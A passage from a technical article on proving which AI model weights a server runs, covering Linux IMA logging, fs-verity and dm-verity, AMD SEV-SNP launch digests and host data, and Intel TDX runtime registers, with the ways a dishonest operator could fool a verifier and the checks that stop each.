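IMA policies often miss files on memory-backed filesystems. Operators sometimes copy weights to one (tmpfs in Linux) to speed up restarts, but the built-in tcb policy excludes tmpfs because temporary files rarely have known digests. The policy above omits that exclusion, so the log also gains an entry for every distinct temporary file that the server account reads.

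IMA now partly addresses the old complaint about scripts. In the present code, an interpreter can request a kernel check before running a script, and IMA then measures the script as if it were a program. IMA does not measure scripts this way if the interpreter never makes the request. According to the IMA documentation, MODULE_CHECK does not cover modules that a program loads into the kernel from memory. The kernel code by Sailer and colleagues now measures these modules as critical data, so the policy above includes that rule too.

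Two policy options can weaken the log even if the policy leaves no file out. The option "pcr=" sends a rule's measurements to a register other than PCR 10. The kernel accepts register numbers that a typical TPM doesn't have (version 6.2.14 accepted any number up to 63), and the resulting records appear in the log with no register backing them. The option permit_directio exempts files that a program opens with direct I/O, a fast mode that bypasses the kernel's file cache and that a weights loader might well use. A verifier should refuse a policy that applies permit_directio to the weights. It should also refuse one that applies "pcr=" to them, unless the quote covers the chosen register and no program can reset that register.

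### fs-verity: a digest that already exists

Hashing every shard at every boot is wasteful if the weights never change. Some Linux filesystems support fs-verity, which hashes the whole file once, when an administrator enables it for that file. The kernel makes the file read-only and builds a Merkle tree by hashing each block, then hashing those hashes in groups until one root hash remains. The file's fs-verity digest is a hash of the root and some metadata, and the kernel can return it without reading the file again.

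With 4-kilobyte blocks and SHA-256, each block of the tree holds 128 hashes. A 5-gigabyte shard has about 1.2 million data blocks, so its tree needs three levels and takes up about 39 megabytes, less than one per cent of the shard's size. The kernel checks each data block against the tree when it reads the block from disk. This also protects against data being replaced after the file is opened, which a single hash taken at the open call cannot do.

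To log these digests, the administrator adds two conditions to the weights rule:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=3f2a9c1e-7b54-4d0e-9a61-c2d8e05f7b19 digest_type=verity template=ima-ngv2
```

The template ima-ngv2 puts the word "verity" or "ima" before the digest, so the verifier knows how to interpret it. An fs-verity digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same shard, so the verifier has to compute its own reference value from a copy of the file, using the same block size and settings. If a shard under this rule has no fs-verity digest, IMA records an all-zero digest to indicate an error.

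### Violations

A hash taken while another program is changing the file may describe contents that no program ever used. IMA cannot prevent such changes, so it records a violation. An "open writers" violation occurs when a program opens a file for reading while another still has it open for writing, for example when a server starts loading a shard before the download has finished. A "time of measure, time of use" violation occurs in the reverse order, for example when an update script opens a shard for writing while the server still has it open for reading.

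In both cases the kernel writes a record whose template hash is all zeros and extends the register with a value of all one bits.

After an open-writers violation, the kernel still hashes the file and logs the result. The verifier then has a digest and a warning that the file may have changed, but cannot tell whether the server loaded the content the digest describes. The violation stays in the register until the machine reboots. An operator can avoid the violation by downloading each shard under a temporary name and renaming it only after the download program has closed the file.

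Harmless violations are common. In the IMA documentation's example, someone causes one by searching the audit log, which the system always has open for writing. But a verifier that excuses violations by file name can be deceived. IMA extends the register with the same string of ones for every violation, so the register does not protect the path in a violation record. An operator could change "model-00001-of-00004.safetensors" to "/var/log/audit/audit.log" in such a record, and the replay would still succeed. It is safer to use a policy that never measures log files and a verifier that rejects every violation.

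### Replaying a log that is still growing

A verifier rejects an entire boot log if the replayed value doesn't match the quote. IMA's log needs a looser test because the kernel keeps adding records while the machine runs, and the quote and the log come from separate requests. For example, the TPM might sign PCR 10 after 5,210 records, and the attestation program might copy the log a moment later, when the log has 5,214. Replaying all 5,214 records would then give a value that doesn't match the quote, even if nobody has tampered with the machine.

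The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* explains why this is manageable. The kernel appends each record before it extends the register, and finishes one such pair before it begins the next. The log therefore holds every record the quote covers, and may hold later ones. The verifier replays the records one at a time, using the string of ones in place of the template hash for a violation, and stops when the result equals the quoted value. If the quote covers several registers, the verifier recomputes the composite digest after each record. In the example it stops at record 5,210 and discards the last four, which the signature does not cover. If no point in the log matches, the verifier rejects the log. Sending the verifier a separate reading of PCR 10 does not help, because the register may change between the reading and the quote.

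Sailer and colleagues suggested that a customer request one quote before a transaction and another after it, and check that the second log begins with the first. Every measured file that a program opened in between appears in the second log. An operator could defeat this by rebooting into an altered system and then back, so the researchers proposed adding a counter that rises at every boot. TPM 2.0 quotes include a reset count that serves the same purpose.

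According to the IMA documentation, a record takes about 300 bytes, and a system has about 5,000 records after boot and up to 100,000 later, compared with a few hundred in the 2004 experiments. The log therefore takes about 1.5 megabytes after boot and up to 30 megabytes later. A policy that measures constantly changing files can produce millions of records. On a dedicated inference server with a sensible policy, the log soon stops growing, and the verifier can store the last value it checked and ask only for newer records.

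Restarting Linux with kexec can break the replay, because kexec starts a new kernel without resetting the hardware. PCR 10 keeps its old value, so the verifier needs the records from both kernels. Linux can carry the old log across, but it copies the log when it loads the new kernel and loses any records added between then and the new kernel's start. The log may then disagree with PCR 10 until the next full reboot.

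### Trimming the log

IMA traditionally never frees the kernel memory that holds the list. In April 2026, Roberto Sassu of Huawei posted the fifth version of the patch series *ima*, which lets a privileged program remove old records. Sassu argues that the list can safely be stored outside the kernel because the TPM makes any change to it detectable.

The series offers two methods. In the first, the program tells the kernel to move the whole list to a staging area, copies it to disk, and then tells the kernel to delete the staged records. In the second, the program reads the list, decides how many records it no longer needs there, and tells the kernel to delete that many from the beginning. The developer Steven Chen wanted to keep only the second method, which needs less code and blocks the list for less time. Zohar accepted both in June 2026, and they are in the third release candidate of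 Linux 7.2 (Linux kernel, *kernel/linux.git/security/integrity, branch v7.2-rc3*, 2026).

The register still reflects records that have been removed from the kernel. In a December 2025 reply to an earlier version of *ima*, Zohar warned that existing verifiers would fail to match the PCRs on a machine with a trimmed list, because they replay the list from its first record. The machine therefore has to save the deleted records and join them to the current ones whenever a new verifier requests the list. If it loses them, only a verifier that had already checked the missing part can continue, and any other verifier has to wait for a reboot.

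By default, the kernel keeps the digests of deleted records and uses them to avoid logging repeats. The ima_flush_htable option in the series discards these digests to save more memory, so weights that the operator swaps out and later restores can appear in the log a second time.

### What leaves no entry

IMA records files, but much of what determines a model's answer is not read from a file. Prompts reach an inference server over the network, so no file hook runs when they arrive. Sailer and colleagues deliberately left such requests out, arguing that a hash of unpredictable input is useless to a verifier, who has no list of acceptable values to compare it with. A system prompt is more like a configuration file, since it is the same for many requests and an auditor can know its digest in advance. IMA logs it if the server reads it from a file that the policy covers, but not if the server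 fetches it from a database.

Weights can bypass the log in the same way. A server that downloads its shards from cloud storage straight into memory never opens a weights file. A server may also read its weights through FUSE, which lets an ordinary program act as a filesystem and can make remote storage look like a local folder. That program can supply one set of bytes when the kernel computes the hash and different bytes when the server reads the file. The IMA documentation therefore calls FUSE filesystems inherently untrusted.

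BPRM_CHECK logs the inference binary but not its command line, where operators often set the model path, numerical precision and context length. The 2004 paper gave the example of the Apache web server, which can load a different configuration file if one is named on the command line. To get these settings logged, an operator has to put them in a file that the server reads, and the verifier has to know that this version of the server ignores settings from anywhere else.

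An IMA record does not identify the program that opened the file. If an operator starts the server with a cheaper model and then runs `sha256sum` on the approved shards, the log gains the same entries as if the server had loaded them. Finding the right digests in the log is therefore weak evidence that the server loaded the approved model. The verifier also has to identify every other file in the log and reject the machine if one of them could be a second model. Even then, the log shows that a program read the approved shards, but not that the server used them to answer a particular customer.

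## AMD SEV-SNP: committing to the workload when the machine starts (from 2020)

AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory and stops the host from altering it. IMA's log grows while the machine runs, and a verifier has to replay it entry by entry, whereas SEV-SNP gives the verifier a few fixed values. The host has to supply everything that goes into those values before the virtual machine runs its first instruction, so an operator who wants them to cover an AI model must choose the model by then.

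AMD (2020) described the design in a white paper in January 2020 and published the first version of the firmware interface that April. SEV-SNP requires a third-generation or later EPYC server processor. The AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the same chip, takes the measurements. It runs AMD's firmware, and the host can only send it commands.

AMD's older SEV technology also measured a guest at launch. According to *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, a document in the source code of the QEMU hypervisor, SEV computed one SHA-256 hash over the guest's firmware, a table of kernel hashes and the initial processor registers. SEV-SNP uses a chain of SHA-384 hashes instead, and a running guest can request a signed report at any time.

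### The launch digest, page by page

The host builds a guest with three commands. SNP_LAUNCH_START sets the launch digest to 48 zero bytes. SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE inserts a page of memory into the guest and updates the digest, and the host repeats it until the initial memory is complete. SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH fixes the digest and makes the guest runnable. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the documentation of a product for running containers in confidential virtual machines, gives a simplified formula for each update:

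LD := Hash(LD ‖ Page ‖ Page Metadata)

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) specifies the same extend rule, with the launch digest (LD) as the register. For every 4 kilobytes of memory, the secure processor fills in a 112-byte record and replaces the digest with the SHA-384 hash of that record.

| Starts at byte | Length in bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | The digest so far |
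| 48 | 48 | SHA-384 hash of the page, or zeros for some page types |
| 96 | 2 | Length of the record (112) |
| 98 | 1 | Page type |
| 99 | 1 | Flag for pages that help migrate the guest to another machine |
| 100 | 4 | Access rights of the guest's less privileged software |
| 104 | 8 | Address of the page in the guest's memory |

If the digest did not cover each page's address, a host could put the right pages in the wrong positions and still get the expected digest. If it did not cover access rights, the host could let ordinary guest software overwrite a page that belongs to a more privileged component. Including the page type prevents the host from passing off ordinary data as a page of initial register values.

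The secure processor hashes the contents of only two of the six page types: normal pages and the pages that hold each virtual processor's starting registers. For the other four, the record holds zeros in place of the hash. One is a page that the firmware fills with zeros. Another is the secrets page, where the firmware puts the keys that the guest uses to communicate with it. A third, the CPUID page, lists the processor features that the host offers the guest. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the firmware checks the values on this page instead of measuring them, and the check helps only if the guest's kernel uses the page at every stage of boot. The last type is explicitly unmeasured, so the host can put anything there. The digest still covers the page's address and type, but guest software has to treat its contents as untrusted input.

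### Why one system has several digests

Any change to the guest's firmware changes the digest, because the hash of every firmware page enters the chain. A 4-megabyte firmware image fills 1,024 pages. On a public cloud, the provider usually supplies this firmware, so a customer needs a new reference value whenever the provider updates it.

The digest also depends on the number of virtual processors. Each one has its own page of starting registers, and according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the secure processor hashes these pages into the chain one after another. A guest with 32 virtual processors therefore has a different digest from one with 16, even if both start from the same files. A service that runs one image on machines with three different virtual processor counts needs three reference values. The page size does not affect the digest, because the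 firmware measures a 2-megabyte page as 512 pages of 4 kilobytes.

In principle, the host could load the model's weights into the initial memory so that the launch digest covers them directly. But 400 gigabytes of weights fill about 98 million pages, and the secure processor would have to compute two hashes for each. Practical designs instead put a hash of the weights in a launch value and leave guest software to check the files.

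How much of that software the digest covers depends on how the guest boots, which may explain why sources disagree. According to enclaive, a vendor of confidential computing software, the report includes the guest's firmware but not its kernel. Edgeless Systems describes a digest that covers the kernel, the initrd (the small file system that Linux uses early in boot) and the kernel command line. If the firmware loads a kernel from an ordinary disk, the launch digest does not cover the kernel. In a direct boot, the host passes the kernel, initrd and command line directly to the guest and puts a table of their hashes in the initial memory. The guest's firmware then starts the kernel only if all three match the table. According to an AMD user guide, this check is limited to guests that use OVMF, the open-source UEFI firmware.

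### Host data: 32 bytes that the host chooses

SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH also accepts a 32-byte value called host data. The firmware does not interpret it and copies it into every report the guest later requests. The command works only while a guest is launching, so it cannot change the value once the guest is running. The table shows where host data and the other launch values appear in the report.

| Report field | Size in bytes | Source | Enters the launch digest? |
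|---|---|---|---|
| Launch digest | 48 | Computed by the secure processor | It is the digest |
| Host data | 32 | Host | No |
| Guest policy | 8 | Host, normally on the guest owner's instructions | No |
| Family ID and image ID | 16 each | Guest owner's signed ID block | No |
| Guest security version | 4 | Guest owner's signed ID block | No |
| Digests of the ID key and author key | 48 each | Computed from the keys supplied with the ID block | No |

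Host data is not part of the launch digest, so one guest image can serve many workloads. The launch digest identifies a general-purpose system, and host data can identify the model that the system is supposed to run.

But the verifier distrusts the host, and the host can write any 32 bytes into the host data field. An operator could copy the published digest of an approved model into the field and run something else. Host data becomes evidence only if guest code covered by the launch digest reads the field, compares it with the policy or manifest the guest received, and stops on a mismatch. The table compares guests with and without this check.

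| What a dishonest host does | Guest that checks host data | Guest that ignores host data |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the approved manifest's digest but passes in a cheaper model's manifest | The guest stops | The guest runs the cheaper model, and the whole report looks correct |
| Writes the cheaper manifest's digest and passes in that manifest | The guest runs, and the verifier finds the wrong host data | The guest runs, and the verifier finds the wrong host data |
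| Boots an altered guest | The verifier finds the wrong launch digest | The verifier finds the wrong launch digest |

The top right case is the dangerous one. The verifier cannot tell from the report whether the guest made the comparison, and has to learn that from the source code of the image that produced the launch digest.

### A worked manifest

Suppose an operator wants to commit to a model in four shards, a server image, a prompt template and a file of agent settings, which lists the tools the agent may call and its permissions. The manifest gives the SHA-256 digest of each file, shortened here:

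```
{
  "weights": {
    "model-00001-of-00004.safetensors": "5be0…d813",
    "model-00002-of-00004.safetensors": "c92e…7a40",
    "model-00003-of-00004.safetensors": "18f7…e26b",
    "model-00004-of-00004.safetensors": "a3d4…0c95"
  },
  "server_image": "e07b…41fc",
  "prompt_template": "66a1…b8d2",
  "agent_settings": "f45c…9e37"
}
```

The operator runs `sha256sum manifest.json`. The result, h, is 32 bytes long, so it fills host data exactly. Because the hash covers the file's exact bytes, the operator has to publish the file itself, not just a list of its contents. The operator then passes h to the hypervisor (QEMU has a host-data option for this) and starts the guest with the manifest and the listed files on an ordinary disk.

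A small program in the measured initrd makes these checks before anything else starts:

1. It copies the manifest from the disk into the guest's protected memory.
2. It requests a report from the secure processor, through the kernel call SNP_GET_REPORT, and reads host data from it. The host carries the request and the answer, but the guest and the firmware encrypt and authenticate both with keys from the secrets page, so the host cannot change the value on the way.
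3. It hashes its copy of the manifest and stops the machine if the result differs from host data.
4. It copies each listed file into protected memory, hashes the copy, and stops if the digest differs from the manifest. Hashing the file on the disk would not be enough, because the host controls the disk and could return different bytes when the server reads the file again.
5. It starts the server with settings from the listed files only, and ignores any that the host supplies in another way.

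A customer or auditor who receives a report from this guest makes a different set of checks:

1. Verify the signature and follow the certificates to AMD's root key. Reject a report without a signature, since the host can set a flag that makes the firmware write zeros there. Check also that the firmware version in the report is recent enough.
2. Confirm that the report data contains the nonce.
3. Read the guest policy. The debugging bit must be 0, because AMD's firmware has commands that decrypt and encrypt a guest's memory for debugging, and a host could use them to change the model after the checks.
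4. Compare the launch digest with the reference value for this image, firmware and number of virtual processors.
5. Compare host data with h, computed from the published manifest.
6. Compare the manifest's entries with the files that the verifier is willing to accept.

Since October 2024, the specification has also allowed the host to request a report about a guest. The launch values in such a report are genuine, but the firmware fills the report data with zeros and uses the privilege level field to mark the report as requested by the host. The report therefore cannot contain a nonce, and a verifier that skips the second check could accept a report that the running guest never requested.

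The third check should also cover migration. The host can move a guest to another machine using a migration agent, a second confidential virtual machine that receives the guest's state, including its launch digest and host data, and passes it on. AMD treats the agent as part of the software that a verifier has to trust and recommends checking its report too. A verifier can avoid having to trust an agent by accepting only policies that forbid migration agents.

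The signing key can also show where the machine is. By default, the firmware signs with a key unique to the chip, but a cloud provider that enrols with AMD can load its own key, and AMD's certificate for that key identifies the provider. A customer could treat a provider's key in the report as a sign that an AI company had followed Imamura's advice to run its machines at a neutral host. How reliable this sign is depends on how carefully the provider handles the key.

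Every verifier currently needs its own way to store these expected values. IETF's early draft for a common format, *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), defines machine-readable entries for SEV-SNP fields, including host data and the minimum policy version.

### Policy hashes in Contrast and Confidential Containers

Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, uses the open-source runtime Kata Containers to run each group of containers in its own confidential virtual machine. The host tells the Kata agent inside the machine which containers to start. A hostile host could ask for the wrong ones, so a Kata policy lists the requests the agent may accept. Kata writes the digest of this policy into host data, and the launch digest covers the kernel, initrd and command line. Contrast also puts a digest of the verifier's nonce and the machine's network key in the report data, which ties a customer's connection to the machine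 that produced the report.

For an AI service, such a policy could list the digest of the server's container image. It would cover the weights only if a listed image contained them or the container checked them itself.

Confidential Containers, whose launch check Imamura described, uses a more general file called init-data. Besides the policy, the file can contain the configuration of the guest's own components, such as the address of the server that releases decryption keys. The configuration needs protection because a host that could change it might direct the guest to a key server the host controls. On SEV-SNP, the file's digest goes into the host data field, and Intel TDX has a comparable launch field.

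These projects treat weights like any other container content. An operator who wants an auditor to see each shard's digest still has to write a manifest like the one above and include it, or its digest, in the policy or init-data.

### Host data in encryption keys

The secure processor can also enforce a commitment without a verifier, by deriving encryption keys from it. When a guest requests a key, the firmware always includes host data in the calculation. The guest could use this key to encrypt weights on its disk. If the host later starts the same image with different host data, the guest gets a different key and cannot decrypt the weights.

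Host data alone is too weak to protect the weights. The key depends on the launch digest only if the guest asks for it. Otherwise, the operator can boot its own image with the same host data, request the same key and read the weights. A guest that seals weights this way should therefore select the launch digest as well, which means encrypting the weights again after every image update.

### The signed ID block

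The guest's owner can use the ID block, an optional 96-byte structure, to restrict what the host launches. The block contains the expected launch digest (48 bytes), a family ID and an image ID (16 bytes each), a format version and a security version (4 bytes each), and the guest policy (8 bytes). The owner signs it with an ID key and can certify that key with a longer-lived author key. The host passes the block, the signatures and the public keys to SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH, and the firmware refuses to start the guest if the launch digest or policy differs from the value in the block or if a signature is invalid.

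The report contains the digest of the ID key, which can simplify the verifier's work. Instead of keeping a reference value for every firmware update and machine size, the verifier can accept any guest with the owner's key and require a minimum security version. But the verifier must then trust whoever holds the key. An AI company that signs its own ID blocks can sign one for any image, and a verifier that checks only the key will accept it. Anjuna's register for the image-signing key involved the same tradeoff, but no program in an SEV-SNP guest can reset the ID key digest.

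The host can also omit the ID block, and the field for the key's digest then contains zeros. A verifier that relies on the block therefore has to check that this field contains the expected key's digest, because a launch can succeed without the block.

Host data is not part of the block, so a host can combine a correctly signed block with any host data. An owner who also wants to sign the manifest's digest could split its 32 bytes between the family ID and the image ID, which the firmware does not interpret. The measured guest code would then check the manifest against those fields.

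Contrast uses the ID block without having any signer. Its developers wanted the firmware's launch check, but did not want customers to have to trust them with a private key. They therefore fix the signature in advance, as the pair r = 2 and s = 1, and compute a public key under which this signature is valid for the given ID block. The standard formula is

Q = r⁻¹(sR − zG) = 2⁻¹(R − zG)

where Q is the public key, z is the hash of the ID block, G is the standard starting point of the elliptic curve, and R is a point on the curve whose horizontal coordinate is r. Two such points exist, giving two possible keys, and Contrast takes the smaller one.

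Nobody generated a private key for Q. Finding one from the signature and the block is computationally infeasible, so no one, including Edgeless Systems, can sign another block under the same key. Any change to the policy or launch digest gives a different Q, so the ID key digest in the report identifies one launch digest and policy rather than a company.

### Weights on a measured disk

The operator can also commit to the weights through the kernel command line, which leaves host data free. This method uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that does for a whole disk what fs-verity does for a single file. The operator puts the weights on a read-only disk and builds a hash tree over the disk, with a 32-byte root. With 4-kilobyte blocks, a 400-gigabyte disk needs a four-level tree of about 3 gigabytes.

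The operator then adds the root hash to the command line, for example as `weights_roothash=9d41…e6f0`. In a direct boot the table in the guest's initial memory contains the hash of the command line, so the launch digest depends on the root hash. The guest goes through these steps:

1. The firmware checks the kernel, initrd and command line against the table.
2. A script in the measured initrd reads the root hash from the command line and runs `veritysetup open`, giving it the data disk, the disk with the tree and the root hash.
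3. The script mounts the resulting device read-only and starts the server from it or from another disk protected in the same way.
4. The kernel checks each block against the tree as the server reads it, and the read fails if the host has changed the block.

This removes the long hashing step at start-up, and the guest no longer has to keep a full copy of the weights in memory. A verifier does not need an event log or a comparison with host data.

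The verifier must compute the right launch digest from the firmware, kernel, initrd, full command line and number of virtual processors. A new version of the weights changes the command line, so every release needs a new digest for each machine size. The verifier must also read the initrd's script. A script that mounted the disk without dm-verity, or accepted weights from a second disk, would also give a stable digest, but that digest would prove nothing about the model.

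An operator can combine the two designs by listing dm-verity root hashes in a manifest and putting the manifest's digest in host data. The kernel still checks every block, but new weights change only the host data and not the guest image, which suits a company that releases models often. Prompt templates and agent settings are small enough for the guest to hash in full.

### No register for later changes

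These commitments are all fixed when the machine starts. If a service starts with a base model and later loads an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a customer has trained, the launch digest and host data stay the same. The operator could list every permitted adapter in the manifest. The report would then show that the guest could load only those adapters, but not which one was in use.

SEV-SNP as AMD specified it has nothing like a PCR. In the January 2025 specification, a guest can send the secure processor nine kinds of request, including requests for reports, derived keys and help with migration, but none extends a measurement. The next revision, 1.58, added two report fields that record security mitigations in the firmware, one as of the guest's launch and one as of the report. Google's *Releases* describes these fields in its notes for a widely used verification library, and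 they do not let a guest extend a measurement either.

Report data keeps no history, so designs usually add a virtual TPM, whose PCRs guest software can extend. Linux IMA, systemd and command-line TPM tools then work in the confidential virtual machine as they do on a PC.

### Tying a virtual TPM to the hardware report

If a virtual TPM runs in the provider's hypervisor, the customer must trust the provider. SEV-SNP also lets the virtual TPM run inside the guest, protected from both the host and the guest's own operating system.

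This uses privilege levels that AMD calls VMPLs, numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 3. Software at level 0 can stop less privileged levels from reading or writing its memory. AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) describes a module that runs at level 0 and offers services to an operating system at a less privileged level. AMD published the first draft in August 2022 and added the virtual TPM in January 2023. The module is part of the guest's initial memory, so the launch digest covers its code.

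A virtual TPM has no manufacturer to certify its endorsement key, so the hardware report takes the certificate's place:

1. The virtual TPM creates its endorsement key in the module's protected memory.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, and the guest's operating system passes it to the module.
3. The module writes a services manifest that contains the public endorsement key. It then computes SHA-512(nonce ‖ services manifest), which is 64 bytes long and fills the report data exactly.
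4. The module requests a hardware report for level 0 with this value.
5. The verifier checks the report's signature, launch digest and policy, repeats the hash, and confirms that the report's privilege level is 0.
6. The verifier can now treat the endorsement key as it would a physical chip's. It requests quotes and replays the logs behind the PCRs.

Without the privilege check in the fifth step, an attacker who controls the guest's operating system could pass off a fake TPM as the real one by requesting a hardware report with the fake TPM's key in the report data. The launch digest would be correct, since the machine started with the right software. The check prevents this because the firmware lets software request reports only for its own privilege level or a less privileged one, so the attacker's report cannot show level 0. This protection assumes that the module stops the operating system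 from reading the level 0 message key, which the firmware places on the secrets page.

The services manifest originally contained only the endorsement key, so the verifier still had to exchange an encrypted secret to connect that key to the attestation key that signs quotes. The March 2026 revision of the specification adds a format that lists attestation keys and storage keys, so a verifier can accept a quote's signing key from the hardware report alone.

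Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on Public Cloud Platforms with AMD SEV SNP* notes that the virtual TPM in a guest's firmware can be stateful or stateless. A stateful one keeps data across restarts, so it needs storage that the host cannot read or replace with an older copy. A stateless one starts afresh at every boot, so the verifier needs a new hardware report each time, but the host has no stored key to steal.

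An AI service can use such a virtual TPM to record an adapter that it loads while running, with the same steps used for weights on a PC. PCR 23 is still a poor choice if the virtual TPM lets ordinary software reset it. The module accepts commands only at locality 0, the least privileged of the TPM's access levels, so on a TPM that follows the PC rules the service cannot record anything in the registers for dynamic launch.

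A customer who relies on these registers must trust the code of the module and its virtual TPM, as well as AMD's chip and firmware, which any SEV-SNP report depends on. A bug in that code could let a compromised operating system forge register values without changing the launch digest. The customer no longer has to trust the hypervisor if someone outside the cloud provider can inspect the module and compute its launch digest. If the provider supplies the module as a closed binary, the digest shows only that the same binary started each time.

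## Intel TDX: four registers that can be extended while the machine runs (from 2020)

Intel introduced Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) in 2020. Like SEV-SNP, TDX protects a virtual machine from its host, but it also gives the virtual machine four registers that software inside it can extend at any time. A TDX guest can therefore record an adapter that it loads an hour after starting, without the virtual TPM that an SEV-SNP guest needs for this.

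The registers belong to the TDX module, a program signed by Intel. It runs on the main processor in a reserved part of memory that neither the host nor the guest can read or change. They can only call the module's functions.

### MRTD, the launch value

According to the module's base specification (Intel, 2025), the host starts the launch digest, MRTD, with a call that initializes a SHA-384 digest. A second call adds a page of initial memory and puts the page's address into the digest. A third, TDH.MR.EXTEND, adds 256 bytes of the page's contents to the digest, so a 4-kilobyte page takes 16 of these calls. A final call closes the digest. The host may leave out the contents of pages that the guest will overwrite anyway. If it left out the contents of a firmware page to slip in altered code, MRTD would differ from the expected value because the digest would lack those 16 steps.

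MRTD does not cover the module's control pages, including those for each virtual processor. Guests with 16 and 32 virtual processors therefore have the same MRTD if they start from the same firmware, whereas SEV-SNP gives them different launch digests.

The host also fills in identifiers when it creates the guest: MRCONFIGID for the configuration of the operating system or runtime, MROWNER for the guest's owner, and MROWNERCONFIG for the workload. They work like SEV-SNP's host data. An operator could put the digest of an artifact manifest in MROWNERCONFIG, but this would prove something only if measured guest code checked the manifest against that digest.

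### The extend call

The four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, hold 48 bytes each and start at zero when the host builds the guest. To record a weights manifest in RTMR3, guest software goes through these steps:

1. It computes the manifest's SHA-384 digest, w, for example with `sha384sum`. The call accepts exactly 48 bytes, so a SHA-256 digest does not fit.
2. The kernel copies w to an address divisible by 64.
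3. The kernel executes the TDCALL instruction and selects function 2, TDG.MR.RTMR.EXTEND. It passes the buffer's physical address in the processor register RCX and the number 3 in RDX.
4. The module computes

RTMR3 = SHA-384(RTMR3 ‖ w)

5. The module returns a result code.

A program that extends a register needs to check the result code, because if it ignores an error it will log an event that is missing from the register. A Linux patch by Intel (2025) distinguishes two such errors, invalid arguments and a busy module. Since version 6.16, the Linux kernel (2025) has also let programs access the TDX registers through files.

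No function sets an RTMR back to zero. An operator who wants a zeroed register has to build a new guest, which ends the server running in the old one.

### What each register contains

For each TDX register, the table lists the contents that Google Cloud documents for its TDX machines and the corresponding TPM registers in the UEFI specification, the standard for PC firmware.

| Register | Who fills it | Contents on Google Cloud | TPM registers it replaces |
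|---|---|---|---|
| MRTD | TDX module, while the host builds the guest | Guest firmware | PCR 0 |
| RTMR0 | Firmware | Firmware settings: the host's description of memory (the hand-off block), hardware tables (ACPI), Secure Boot settings | PCRs 1 and 7 |
| RTMR1 | Firmware | Boot loader (shim and GRUB) | PCRs 2–6 |
| RTMR2 | Boot loader | Kernel and its command line | PCRs 8–15 |
| RTMR3 | Programs in the guest | Whatever the user records | None |

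Other platforms divide the boot differently. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), a review of the first version of TDX, describes RTMR1 as holding measurements of the kernel, initrd and boot parameters, and RTMR2 as holding those of applications. This is probably because firmware measures any program it starts into RTMR1, which covers PCR 4, and without GRUB the first such program is the kernel. A reference value for RTMR1 or RTMR2 from one cloud may therefore be wrong on another, even for the same kernel.

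RTMR3 is left for the user because no TPM register corresponds to it. Intel's *TdxMeasurementLib header file* (2025), part of the firmware's source code, lists MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 and nothing further, so firmware that follows it never writes to RTMR3. The register is still zero when the first application starts. A verifier can then compute

SHA-384(0 ‖ w)

for a weights manifest without knowing anything about the platform, and the value is the same on every cloud. For the same reason the verifier must also check MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2, which identify the software that made the entry.

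### TPM events in TDX registers

Firmware developers had spent years writing code that measures boot events into numbered PCRs. For TDX, they kept that code and added a step that translates PCR numbers into TDX register numbers. Boot loaders use the same translation through a function that the firmware provides.

The register numbers in a TDX event log are easy to misread, because 0 stands for MRTD, 1 for RTMR0, and so on up to 4 for RTMR3. For example, GRUB's record of the kernel command line, which belongs in PCR 8 on a PC, has the number 3 in a TDX log, but the verifier must replay it into RTMR2. edk2-devel's *OvmfPkg/TdTcg2Dxe*, a patch to the open-source firmware, corrected an error in this mapping and replaced a comment that had left out PCR 6.

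Firmware code by Intel (2025) shows the path of a single event. Suppose the firmware wants to measure the hand-off block, which it treats as an event for PCR 1:

1. It calls TdxHashLogExtendEvent with the PCR number, an event type, a description and the data.
2. The function checks that the machine is a TDX guest and translates PCR 1 into log number 1.
3. It refuses the event if the PCR has no TDX counterpart, or if the counterpart is MRTD, which nobody can extend after the build. An event for PCR 0 therefore fails.
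4. It subtracts 1 to get RTMR0, hashes the data with SHA-384 and extends the register with the digest.
5. If the extension succeeds, the function saves the event type, description and digest in a memory structure for the next stage of the firmware, which adds them to the log.

The finished log uses the record format of TPM logs. *The Realm Measurements Log*, a design note on Arm's confidential virtual machines, gives an example record for the ACPI tables, which contains a register number, an event type, a count of digests, the hash algorithm, the digest, the length of the description, and the description "ACPI DATA". With one SHA-384 digest, the record is 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 48 + 4 + 10 = 76 bytes.

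Steps 4 and 5 extend the register before writing to the log, whereas IMA logs first and extends afterwards. The firmware interface, as defined in the source code of Google's Fuchsia operating system, has an error code for an event that reached the register but not the log. A verifier cannot replay such a log unless it can guess the missing digest. IMA's order is safer for a program that records weights, because a surplus entry at the end of a log does no harm.

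The firmware passes the log to Linux through an ACPI table called CCEL, which contains the log's address. Linux reserves that memory so that nothing overwrites the log, and makes the log readable as a file under /sys/firmware/acpi/tables/data. An attestation program reads the file and sends it with the quote.

Log entries for boot programs and ACPI tables need special care in verification. The digest of a boot program is an Authenticode hash, according to the firmware code in the QEMU source tree. This hash skips the parts of the file that hold its signature, so running `sha384sum` on the GRUB file gives a different value. The host writes the ACPI tables, and a malicious host could use them to weaken the kernel's settings or point to an unmeasured initrd. The tables also vary with the number of processors and the amount of memory, so RTMR0 depends on the machine's size, which MRTD leaves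 out. *The Realm Measurements Log* suggests that the host declare these parameters in the log so that the verifier can generate the same tables and compare their hash.

Arm's confidential virtual machines have a similar set of registers, one for the initial state and four extensible ones (REM0 to REM3), and the UEFI specification maps PCRs to them in the same way.

### From registers to a signed quote

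An SEV-SNP guest gets a signed report from AMD's security processor in one step. TDX needs two, because the processor first produces a report that only the same machine can check. The usual sequence is:

1. A program in the guest supplies 64 bytes of report data, typically with the verifier's nonce, and the kernel calls TDG.MR.REPORT.
2. The module collects the guest's values (MRTD, the four RTMRs and the launch fields) in one block, and its own version and digest in another. A header contains the SHA-384 hash of each block and the report data.
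3. The processor adds a message authentication code to the header. This is a keyed hash, and only the processor has the key.
4. The guest sends the report to the host and asks for a quote.
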